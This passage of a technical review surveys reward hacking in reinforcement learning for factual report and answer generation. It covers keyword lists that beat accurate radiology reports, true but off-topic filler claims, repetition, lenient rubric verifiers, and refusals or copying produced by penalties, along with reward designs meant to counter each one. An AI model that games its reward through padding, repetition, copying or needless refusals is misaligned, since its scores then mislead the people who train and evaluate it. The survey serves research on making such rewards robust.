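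The string outscores the usable report partly because the extractor finds entities in it, even though a reader cannot tell which finding each "no" belongs to. The extractor was trained on reports by radiologists, so little in its training taught it to reject such text. The other cause is the matching rule, which rewards shared wording. The usable report has "Cardiac silhouette is unremarkable" where the reference has "The heart size is normal", and its sentence about the bones also differs in wording, so the second half of the report earns almost nothing. The string repeats the reference's vocabulary, and it would probably have lost to a usable report that did the same.

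A policy never sees the reference, so it would have to guess these words. That is easy for a normal report and much harder for an unusual finding. *REVA-PO* does not attribute the string to a trained model, and its training results suggest that the reward did not produce such text on a large scale:

| Reward | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.118 | 0.156 | 0.474 |
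| RadGraph F1 | 0.123 | 0.165 | 0.480 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.143 | 0.170 | 0.506 |

CheXpert F1 is a label score like CheXbert F1, but it uses an older labelling program. Training on RadGraph F1 slightly improved every score in the table. The keyword string has a BLEU score of 0.029, so a model that wrote mostly such strings could hardly have reached 0.123.

Gundersen and colleagues got a far worse result from a RadGraph reward, and their model wrote very short reports instead of long lists. The KL penalty may explain some of the difference. Its weight was 0.01 in their runs, while REVA-PO varies it between 0.05 and 0.12. These weights should be comparable because both algorithms divide advantages by the group's standard deviation.

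In an earlier case, from 2017, Liu and colleagues found that image captioning models trained with SPICE as the only reward tended to produce ungrammatical captions with repeated phrases. This was mostly because SPICE does not measure grammar or penalise repetition. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed SPIDEr, which combines SPICE, to reward content, with CIDEr, to reward wording.

### Word overlap as the alternative

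*REVA-PO* uses BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, as its reward. Training with CheXpert F1 instead collapsed early every time, which the paper attributes to the wide spread of F1 values within a group. For example, if the reference has one positive label, a report with only that label scores 1, a report that adds a wrong label scores 0.67, and a report that misses the right one scores 0.

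This explanation is incomplete. A wide spread does not by itself make the updates larger, because their algorithm divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Training on BLEU-4 also collapsed when they removed the KL penalty. Other groups have trained on labels without such trouble. *MRG-R1* (2025) uses GRPO with a reward for agreement between the findings extracted from the two reports, and found this better than token-level supervision. Zhang, Malon and colleagues also used a CheXbert score as a reward, which improved their results on rare findings.

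The main argument for BLEU-4 is that it usually pushes training in the same direction as the labels. The researchers sampled four reports for each of 2,130 validation images and calculated each report's advantage under both scores. The two advantages had the same sign for 75.6% of reports before reinforcement learning and 80.5% after it. The same report ranked highest under both scores in 61.9% of groups before and 78.2% after.

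An agreement of 75.6% is well above the 50% or so expected from two unrelated scores, but for about one report in four, the labels do not support the direction in which BLEU-4 pushes the policy. *REVA-PO* gives no such figure for RadGraph F1, so it is unclear whether RadGraph F1 agrees with the labels any less. The rise after training is also hard to interpret. If a group contains four identical reports, every advantage is zero under both scores, and the formula counts this as agreement. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's samples more alike, which may explain some of the rise.

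The comparison between the finished models may also favour BLEU-4. Every three epochs, training restarts from the checkpoint with the best validation score, which gives RadGraph F1 a tenth of the weight of each word-overlap metric. If the run trained on RadGraph F1 followed the same procedure, its checkpoints were chosen largely for word overlap.

BLEU-4 also has a serious flaw of its own, because it can score a false report far above an accurate one. The reference in the keyword example contains the sentence "There is no pleural effusion or pneumonia." Copying the whole reference but changing "no" to "a" produces a report of disease in a healthy patient. Its BLEU-4, calculated without punctuation, is about 0.87. The usable report, which gets the findings right in different words, has a BLEU score of 0.167.

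These results are a good reason to include word overlap in a reward, because it keeps keyword lists from scoring well, but they are weak evidence that word overlap measures accuracy better than a fact score does. The 75.6% figure comes from fluent reports written by a supervised model, in which wording and findings tend to correlate, and a policy can drift away from such reports during training.

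### True statements off the subject

With a claim-support reward, a policy can pad its answers with *filler claims*, which the evidence supports but which do not address the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues saw a model do this when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model correctly called him an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law. A short, useful answer would have said that Wildes is known for defending John Lennon against deportation.

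Every component of the scorer can work perfectly on such an answer. The extractor finds real claims and the verifier correctly accepts them, but the scorer doesn't check whether they concern Leon Wildes. Chen and colleagues also imagine a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. It would be useless but score very highly on precision and detail.

Filler can raise the reward more than correcting errors does. Suppose an answer has ten claims, five of them false and unsupported. The policy could delete the false claims, or it could keep them and add 40 true statements about something else. The last column shows the score that includes recall, from SAFE and VeriScore, for $K = 21$.

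| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | $F/(T+1)$ | $F_1@21$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| False claims deleted | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 40 filler claims added | 45 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| An unrelated article recited | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Under plain precision, deleting the false claims scores higher than burying them among supported ones. Burying them scores slightly higher under smoothed precision, and much higher under $F_1@K$, which also rewards the number of supported claims. Adding a claim raises expected smoothed precision when its probability of being supported exceeds $F/(T+1)$. This threshold is always below 1, so adding a claim that is certain to have support always raises the score.

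A fact-overlap reward gives some protection against filler, because filler that is not in the reference lowers precision. This protection fails when the references contain the same filler, such as the routine normal findings in X-ray reports.

The relevance term in Chen and colleagues' reward is meant to prevent answers like the one about Wildes. That answer is a single example, so it does not show how often trained models write filler.

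### Repetition

The easiest way to add filler is to repeat a statement already in the answer. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, encountered this when training a model with 0.7 billion parameters to write a short justification before answering a question. Their method, MARIO, resembles reinforcement learning. The model writes justifications, a program sorts them into bins by reward, and the model learns to associate a special token with each bin. When the model is later used, it receives the token for the best bin.

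Researchers wanted to reward a small model for factually accurate justifications on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. A dedicated fact-checking system was too slow because it needed a web request for every score. They instead asked a larger language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, whether each justification was factually correct, and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. The small model began to repeat itself. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote, "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat."

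Ramnath and colleagues then added a reward for *diversity*, which multiplies the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences in the text. The repeated sentence has a diversity of

$$\frac{6}{11}\times\frac{6}{10}\times\frac{6}{9} \approx 0.22,$$

and deleting the second copy raises this to 1. The model duly began to write incomplete justifications. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to experience hypothermia, it defined hypothermia and stopped there, without mentioning how hot Venus is.

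They attribute this to weak or incompatible rewards, and a judge that outputs only yes or no is crude. But the judge's verdict was correct in the first example, since a snow leopard is a cat, and a perfect fact-checker would also have accepted the sentence both times. The reward had no criterion for whether the justification helps to answer the question, and the diversity term did not add one. The evidence is a few examples without any rates, so it shows that the exploit occurs but not how common it is.

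The reward for repeating a statement depends on how the scorer counts. RadGraph F1 and SPICE compare sets, so a second mention doesn't change the score. A scorer that keeps a list of claims counts a supported statement each time it appears. Removing exact duplicates helps only a little, because a model can rephrase. In an example from Ramnath and colleagues, a larger model wrote that Fiat Chrysler is "a brand of automobiles" and then that it is "a brand of cars".

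In 2024, Jiang and colleagues found that anyone can inflate FActScore and similar measures by adding obvious or repeated claims to a text. Their tool, Core, selects informative claims that don't duplicate one another before the scorer counts them. The original scores are correct by their own rule, since each copy of a true claim is true, but that rule gives every claim equal weight.

Nor is the problem limited to scores that count claims, as the repetitive reports from Hein and colleagues' GREEN-trained model show.

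### Vague text that a weak verifier accepts

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a wrong score and an incomplete one within the same experiments. Their reward is a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for one question, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." A verifier decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

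$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. When the criteria are facts that the answer should state, this is a weighted form of recall.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each subject had one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the results but was not used in training. Before training, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were criteria it wrongly accepted.

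Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation as the share, by weight, of the verifier's newly accepted criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit was for content that the panel did not find in the answers. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

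Under the weak verifier, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, so it did not reveal the problem. In that run, scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The run with the strong verifier ended at 0.316. Starting from a larger policy did not help. The share of wrongly credited criteria in medicine rose by about 25 points with 14 and 32 billion parameters, as it had with 7 billion.

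The researchers used language models to sort all 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria by cause:

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion that had several parts.
- In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something that the answer only implied, or for a claim without its required explanation.
- In 29%, the verifier matched too loosely. Usually it accepted text on the right topic in place of the specific claim.

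This last error is similar to an extractor giving credit to a keyword list. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but both made the three kinds of error in nearly the same proportions.

On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, the panel's members and the strong verifier matched the experts' grades about equally well, all with F1 scores of around 80 out of 100. Some of the 15–28% may therefore be the panel's mistakes, although requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes this less likely.

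Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric. Across the four main runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's best score. But it can only show that the policy has stopped moving towards the rubric, so it misses anything the rubric leaves out.

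### A correct checklist that leaves things out

The strong-verifier run in medicine shows what this blind spot can hide. The panel compared answers from the trained model with answers from the original one on 500 questions. With the rubric in hand, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

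| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Verifier mistakes cannot explain this reversal, since the panel itself applied the rubric in the first comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' content is the cause. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should include. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults, including 3.6 percentage points for being correct. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might be wrong, bloated or misleading.

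Training changed the answers accordingly. They met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the criteria for avoiding something, down from 51.6%. Criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, gained the most of any category, rising from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add such a disclaimer to almost any medical answer, regardless of the question. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

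The fall in factual correctness could reflect longer answers rather than a higher error rate, because the rating scale counts errors regardless of length. An answer with one or two false claims gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. If 10% of a model's claims are false, an answer with ten claims has one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 40 claims has four errors and gets a 3.

A separate count of claims suggests that something like this happened. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for including something also contained more incorrect claims (correlation 0.20). The correlation with the *share* of incorrect claims was practically zero (−0.01). So the study shows that the longer answers contained more false statements, as in Lin and colleagues' biographies, but not that their factual precision fell. The additional false statements may still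 matter to a patient who acts on one.

The judges' instructions also account for some of the preference for the original model. The prompt without the rubric told them to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter one that is fully accurate, which is a reasonable standard for medical advice. But conciseness and relevance fell too far for the instructions to account for all of the preference.

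When judging without the rubric, GPT-5.4 preferred the original model's answers overall in all four runs. The trained model came closest in the science run with the strong verifier, where it won 37.6% of comparisons. When the panel repeated the medical comparison on HealthBench questions, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points and factual correctness by 0.42, so the size of the effect depends on the questions.

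Li and colleagues' checklist of supported facts has the same gap as these rubrics when it is the only reward. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on a rebalanced rubric, so it is unclear whether more weight on avoiding errors would have prevented the decline in the medical answers. They also ran each configuration only once.

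## Changing the reward to remove these incentives

A developer who finds a policy leaving out facts or padding its answers can add a term to the reward, change what the scorer counts, or keep the policy closer to its starting model. Each change removes one way of earning reward, but it also has a drawback and sometimes creates another way of earning reward.

| Remedy | Exploit it addresses | Cost or new exploit |
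|---|---|---|
| Detail or recall term | Omission | A weight to tune; true but general statements |
| Relevance judge | Filler | A judge to exploit; another model call per answer |
| Counting each claim once | Repetition | A similarity threshold to tune; distinct facts merged |
| Penalty for each false claim | Guessing | Hedging; verifier mistakes count for more |
| Length-matched pairs | Short answers after DPO | Fewer pairs; no protection against filler |
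| Sum of several scores | Exploits that only one score rewards | Weights to tune; losses on one score traded for gains on another |
| Reward only for error-free answers | Filler; errors hidden among true claims | Short answers and refusals; groups with no signal |
| KL penalty | Text unlike the starting model's | Slower training; good changes held back too |

### Detail and relevance terms

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested the parts of their reward for long-form answers by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of them. The weight $\lambda$ applies to the detail term and $\mu$ to the relevance judge. All figures are averages over six benchmarks, and win rates are against the original model.

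| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
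| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but the trained model won only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a small reward term for detail improved both precision and detail further, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The researchers found that these answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

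Replacing the detail term with the relevance term still left precision 23.1 points above the original model's and raised the win rate to 54.4%. Adding a small detail term to this reward produced 13% more supported claims but lowered precision by one point and the win rate slightly. The heavier detail term produced 88% more supported claims than the original model, but the win rate dropped to 45.7%, so some of the filler had probably returned.

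In two pairs of runs that differ only in the relevance term, adding the term raised the win rate by 11 points without a detail term and by 15 points with one. This is good evidence that the term improved the answers as rated by a stronger judge, though *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that it contributed little in a smaller reproduction.

The effect of the detail term is less certain. At $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while five points of precision add 0.05. The table doesn't include variation between runs, so some of the difference between the second and third rows could be chance.

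### Why precision alone increased detail

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that a model rewarded only for precision learns to write short answers, yet the model they trained this way wrote more supported claims. One reason, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out, is that the smoothing gives a higher reward for more claims at the same precision. But the effect is tiny for answers of this length. At a precision of 56%, going from 31 claims to 40 adds 0.004 to the reward.

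The model's state before reinforcement learning offers a better explanation. After supervised training, it produced 17.5 supported claims per answer at a precision of 55.9%, which implies about 31 claims in total. If the precision-only run began from that model, as the main run did, it added about 12 supported claims per answer and removed about four unsupported ones. Both changes raise precision. At the start, any new claim with more than a 54% chance of support was worth adding, and general statements on a familiar subject easily meet that standard. The warning about short answers is based only on the other way to raise precision, which is to delete doubtful claims.

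Online training also reduces the advantage that short answers get from luck. Keeping only the most precise of several answers discards the unlucky short ones, but online training scores them too and makes them less probable. If every claim is equally likely to be supported, short and long answers have the same expected precision, so the good and bad luck of short answers cancel out.

### Length-matched pairs

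To keep DPO from teaching the policy to prefer short answers, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues accepted a pair only if the lengths $l_c$ and $l_r$ of the chosen and rejected answers satisfied

$$\left|1-\frac{l_c}{l_r}\right| \le 0.1$$

and the gap in precision was above 10 points. About 4,000 questions yielded 3,700 pairs, so the filter cost little data.

After DPO on these pairs, supported claims rose from 17.5 to 25.7 per answer, so the policy did not shorten its answers to gain precision. It is unclear how much the matching contributed, because there was no run on unmatched pairs. The matching did not preserve relevance, and the win rate fell from 51.0% to 37.8%. Two answers of equal length can still contain different amounts of filler, and the preferred answer in each pair was the one with the higher share of supported claims.

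### Counting each claim once

A scorer can remove the gain from repetition by merging claims that state the same fact before counting them. RadGraph F1 already does this for identical entities, while VeriScore credits repeated claims. Deciding which claims are the same is difficult, because a similarity threshold loose enough to catch a paraphrase may also merge "a left effusion" with "a right effusion".

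Another option is to subtract a penalty for repetition. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) does this for sentences in the reasoning of small models. A simple version penalizes each sentence once for every earlier sentence it resembles. Five versions of one sentence form ten pairs, so the policy receives ten penalties for four repetitions. This version punished long outputs too heavily, and the researchers switched to penalizing only sentences that really repeat an earlier one. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) penalizes both redundant and contradictory facts, but for a model that describes the state of a simulated environment. Neither paper shows how much removing duplicates would improve long factual answers.

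### Penalties for false claims

Suppose each supported claim adds $u_1$ to the reward and each false one subtracts $u_2$. Stating a claim then raises the expected reward when its probability of being true exceeds $u_2/(u_1+u_2)$, whatever the rest of the answer contains. Answering or declining a short question likewise depends on a fixed threshold. *Only Say What You Know* derives this threshold for choosing which reasoning steps an answer should rely on. A developer who considers a false claim three times as harmful as a true one is useful can set $u_2 = 3u_1$, which gives a threshold of 75%.

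However, a sum of this kind has no upper limit, so every safe filler claim adds another $u_1$. The sum also depends on the verifier distinguishing false claims from inconclusive ones. Most claims that VeriScore marks as unsupported are inconclusive, and a large $u_2$ would teach the policy to avoid true statements that search snippets do not confirm.

The policy may also respond by hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training image captioners, multiplies the reward by

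$$\exp\!\big(-c\,\max(0,\,n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big),$$

where $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of ambiguous phrases and $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that grows with length. A caption of 150 to 300 words gets one to three free hedges. With $c = 0.2$, for example, five hedges above the allowance would cut the reward by 63%. Such a factor works only on positive rewards, since shrinking a negative reward makes it better.

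### Binary RAR

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, propose a reward that gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Their *binary retrieval-augmented reward* (Binary RAR) is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction between } y \text{ and the evidence,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Before training, a web search collects up to ten pages for each prompt, using a known response as the query. During training, a retriever picks the eight passages most relevant to the policy's answer. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, then checks the whole answer against these passages for contradictions. Because it does not split the answer into claims, training is two to four times faster than with a VeriScore reward.

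Filler doesn't raise the reward under this rule. An answer with five correct claims already gets the full reward, and a sixth claim could only lower it by introducing a contradiction. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. This factor is the same for all answers without a contradiction, so they keep the relative probabilities they had under the starting model.

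The reward does not penalize omissions, so a refusal, which contains no contradiction, gets the same reward as a correct answer. Longer answers are also riskier. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has a 59% chance of containing no errors, and one with 30 claims has a 4% chance. Only the KL penalty counteracts the resulting incentive to give short answers. In one set of runs, a penalty weight of 0.001 led to overly short, uninformative answers, and 0.003 prevented this. But Chen, Asai and colleagues used 0.001 successfully for their main 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the smaller one, so a developer has to tune the weight for each model.

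An invented detail also earns full reward if the retrieved pages do not mention the subject.

### Binary and graded rewards compared

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on several rewards. The error columns give the percentage of wrong claims in long answers and the percentage of short questions answered wrongly. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge general answer quality.

| Training | Errors, long answers | Errors, short questions | AlpacaEval |
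|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO, length-matched pairs | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| General quality judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Graded VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Binary RAR reduced errors slightly more than VeriScore in long answers and much more on short questions, with almost no loss on AlpacaEval. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims the model learned to leave out were mostly false.

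The trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the short questions in PopQA, a test about entities of varying popularity. When the researchers made it guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

The comparison is probably unfair to graded rewards, because the VeriScore baseline appears to lack the relevance term. Its 12-point loss on AlpacaEval resembles the low win rate of the precision-only run by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. A binary score is also not enough by itself. Quality still declined when Chen, Asai and colleagues turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a cutoff of 0.5. It also declined when they rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, because the policy wrote correct but less relevant statements.

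*Only Say What You Know* trained five models with both rewards, this time with detail and relevance terms in the graded reward. The table shows $F_1@K$ averaged over five sets of long-answer questions. The last column gives results for the study's own method before its optional second stage.

| Model | Before training | Graded reward | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
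| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The two rewards were never more than 0.7 points apart. Their gains on Llama-3.1-8B came from recall, which rose from 68% to about 81%, while precision stayed near 63%. Some of the rise in recall may come from an earlier supervised stage that taught the Llama models to reason.

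The studies' results for Binary RAR also differ on the same model, Qwen3-8B. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the share of wrong claims in biographies fell from 76% to 46%. In the later study, precision on biographies was 31% before training and 30% after. The studies used different prompts and scorers, and the later runs may have changed the model less. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the large advantage of Binary RAR in the first study is a weak reason to prefer it to a graded reward with a relevance term.

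### Marking doubtful steps

The calibration-aware method in *Only Say What You Know* uses supervised training instead of a reward:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. VeriScore rates each reasoning step by the share of its claims that have support.
3. A threshold turns each rating into a label, reliable or unreliable.
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, dropping or softening whatever depends on unreliable steps and adding nothing new.
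5. The model trains on the labelled reasoning followed by the rewritten answer.

The model thus learns to label its own steps and to use those labels when it writes the answer. For Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, and recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. Thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5 worked best, and higher values removed too many useful statements.

In the optional second stage, a larger model trained in the same way corrects a smaller one on the smaller model's own outputs. This raised recall on Qwen3-8B to 76.8% at nearly the same precision. A drawback is that the method depends on GPT-5 for the training answers. The comparison with the two rewards is also somewhat biased in the method's favour, since VeriScore supplied its labels and GPT-5 ran the evaluation.

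### When a penalty moves the exploit

A penalty against one exploit can push the policy into another. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied models that answer from retrieved passages and earn reward for the share of sentences that the passages support. Copied sentences almost always have support, so copying is the easiest way to earn reward. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B and tested it on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. In the table, all columns except length are percentages. A vacuous sentence is one the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

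| Training | Reward | Exact match | Copied text | Refusals | Vacuous sentences | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 73.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 13.7 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 60.0 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 36.9 |

Plain GRPO nearly doubled copying and shortened the answers to 14 words. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. The copy penalty reduced copying but led the model to decline most questions. With either penalty, the reward rose above the starting model's, but exact match, which checks for the expected short answers, fell.

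Matching the two responses in each DPO pair for the amount of copied text again gave only partial protection. Copied text rose to 44.9% with matched pairs, compared with 53.4% with ordinary pairs.

Part of the trouble is that a sum lets the policy accept a loss on one term for a gain on another. Pham and colleagues instead multiply three tests for each sentence $s$, so that failing any of them gives zero credit:

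$$r_s = \mathbb{1}[\text{not copied}]\;\mathbb{1}[\text{not vacuous}]\;\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{\ln p_s}{\ln 0.5}\right).$$

$p_s$ is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence. The reward is 0.85 at a probability of 0.9 and falls to 0.26 at 0.6. Training then compares each sentence with all sentences in the group's answers, instead of comparing whole answers. A copied or vacuous sentence always gets the lowest advantage in its group, even when the rest of its answer is excellent.

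Across four models and five test sets, this method reduced the error rate of sentences that the models wrote themselves by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Human annotators found 24.8% of one trained model's sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%. Removing the copy test raised copied text from 22% to 33%, and removing the vacuity test doubled the error rate on expert-written questions. Because the method rewards supported sentences but not refusals, trained models also refuse less often when the passages don't contain the answer.

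Sums can still work when their terms have different exploits, as the success of RadCliQ on X-ray reports suggests.

The KL penalty is useful alongside any of these rewards, but it penalizes harmful and helpful changes alike. It also requires a suitable starting model. Li and colleagues, who train directly from a pretrained model, use a small preference model instead of the penalty.

### A reward for a task with references

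Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write chest X-ray reports and has a radiologist's report for each image. A reasonable first choice of reward is the average of three scores with different weaknesses: RG_ER (the looser of the two RadGraph rewards that use relations), an F1 score over the diseases that CheXbert marks as present, and GLEU. The table applies this reward to the reference "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax.", assuming the extractors make no mistakes.

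| Generated report | RadGraph | Labels | GLEU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | 0.89 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | 0.80 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| "Left pleural effusion." | 0.75 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| "Small left pleural effusion. Pneumothorax." | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| "No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | 0.50 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

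The average scores the report with the invented pneumothorax lower than the one with the wrong side, whereas RadGraph scores them equally. It also penalizes the policy more for omitting "No pneumothorax". GLEU also protects against keyword lists, because all six words of the reference in shuffled order score at most about 0.5 unless longer phrases survive.

A report that places a finding on the wrong side still gets a reward of 0.80. Halving the reward when a matched finding is on the opposite side would lower this to 0.40, though this rule is untested. The developer also has to define the label score for healthy patients, for example as 1 when neither report contains a disease.

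If the algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, a KL weight of 0.05 is a sensible starting value. This is the lower end of the range in *REVA-PO* and five times the weight in the RadGraph run that collapsed into short reports.

### A reward for a task without references

The table uses the earlier example of a long answer to a general question, with five true and five false claims. The policy can correct this answer, pad it, or replace it with an unrelated article. The third column adds 0.1 for relevance, assuming the judge prefers only the corrected answer. The fourth counts a supported claim only if it is also relevant, but still divides by the total number of claims. The last column assumes that the evidence contradicts at least one false claim.

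| Answer | $F/(T+1)$ | With relevance judge | Relevant claims only | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| False claims deleted | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 40 filler claims added | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Unrelated article recited | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |

A relevance weight of 0.1 makes the corrected answer score higher than the padded one, but it would take a weight above 0.15 to make it score higher than the recited article. Counting only relevant claims solves both problems in the example, but requires another judgement for every claim. These judgements often wrongly exclude relevant claims. In an audit in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, only 55% of the claims that a language model removed as irrelevant were really irrelevant, so a policy could lose reward for useful context.

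The tested option, which combines smoothed precision with a relevance judge, merges duplicate claims and has no detail term, is therefore the better starting point for answers of several paragraphs. The developer can try relevance weights of 0.1 and 0.2, and add the filter for individual claims only if filler persists.

Binary RAR suits short answers, or uses where one false statement does more harm than a missing detail. It needs a starting model that already writes some answers without contradictions, because a group in which every answer gets 0 provides no training signal. If 5% of answers have no contradictions, only 34% of groups of eight contain both rewards, compared with 94% of groups if 30% of answers have none. Scoring a few hundred groups before training shows how many contain both.

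## Checking whether a trained model became more accurate

A higher score after training doesn't prove that a model makes fewer factual errors, because the score can also rise through refusals, filler, a lenient judge or chance. The most thorough check of published methods so far is *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, an October 2026 preprint in which Amatya, Setty and colleagues rebuilt five methods and tested them side by side. It is the main source for the audit below, which starts with the comparisons that take the least effort and ends with human checking and significance tests.

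### Five methods in their original setups

FLAME and FactAlign train offline, while KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO train online. FactGRPO is Amatya and colleagues' name for Chen and colleagues' method for long answers. FAITH estimates whether the model can answer a question correctly by sampling several answers and measuring how consistent they are. It adds this estimate to the prompt, then trains the model with PPO, rewarding correct answers and appropriate refusals.

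Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in the setup of its own paper. None of the five reproduced completely.

| Method | Quantity | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | FActScore on biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME | Win rate against ordinary preference training (%) | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| FactAlign | Change in $F_1@100$ after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions (%) | 1.9 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 5.7 |
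| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies (%) | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| FAITH | Average gain in precision from PPO (points) | +1.2 | +0.3 |

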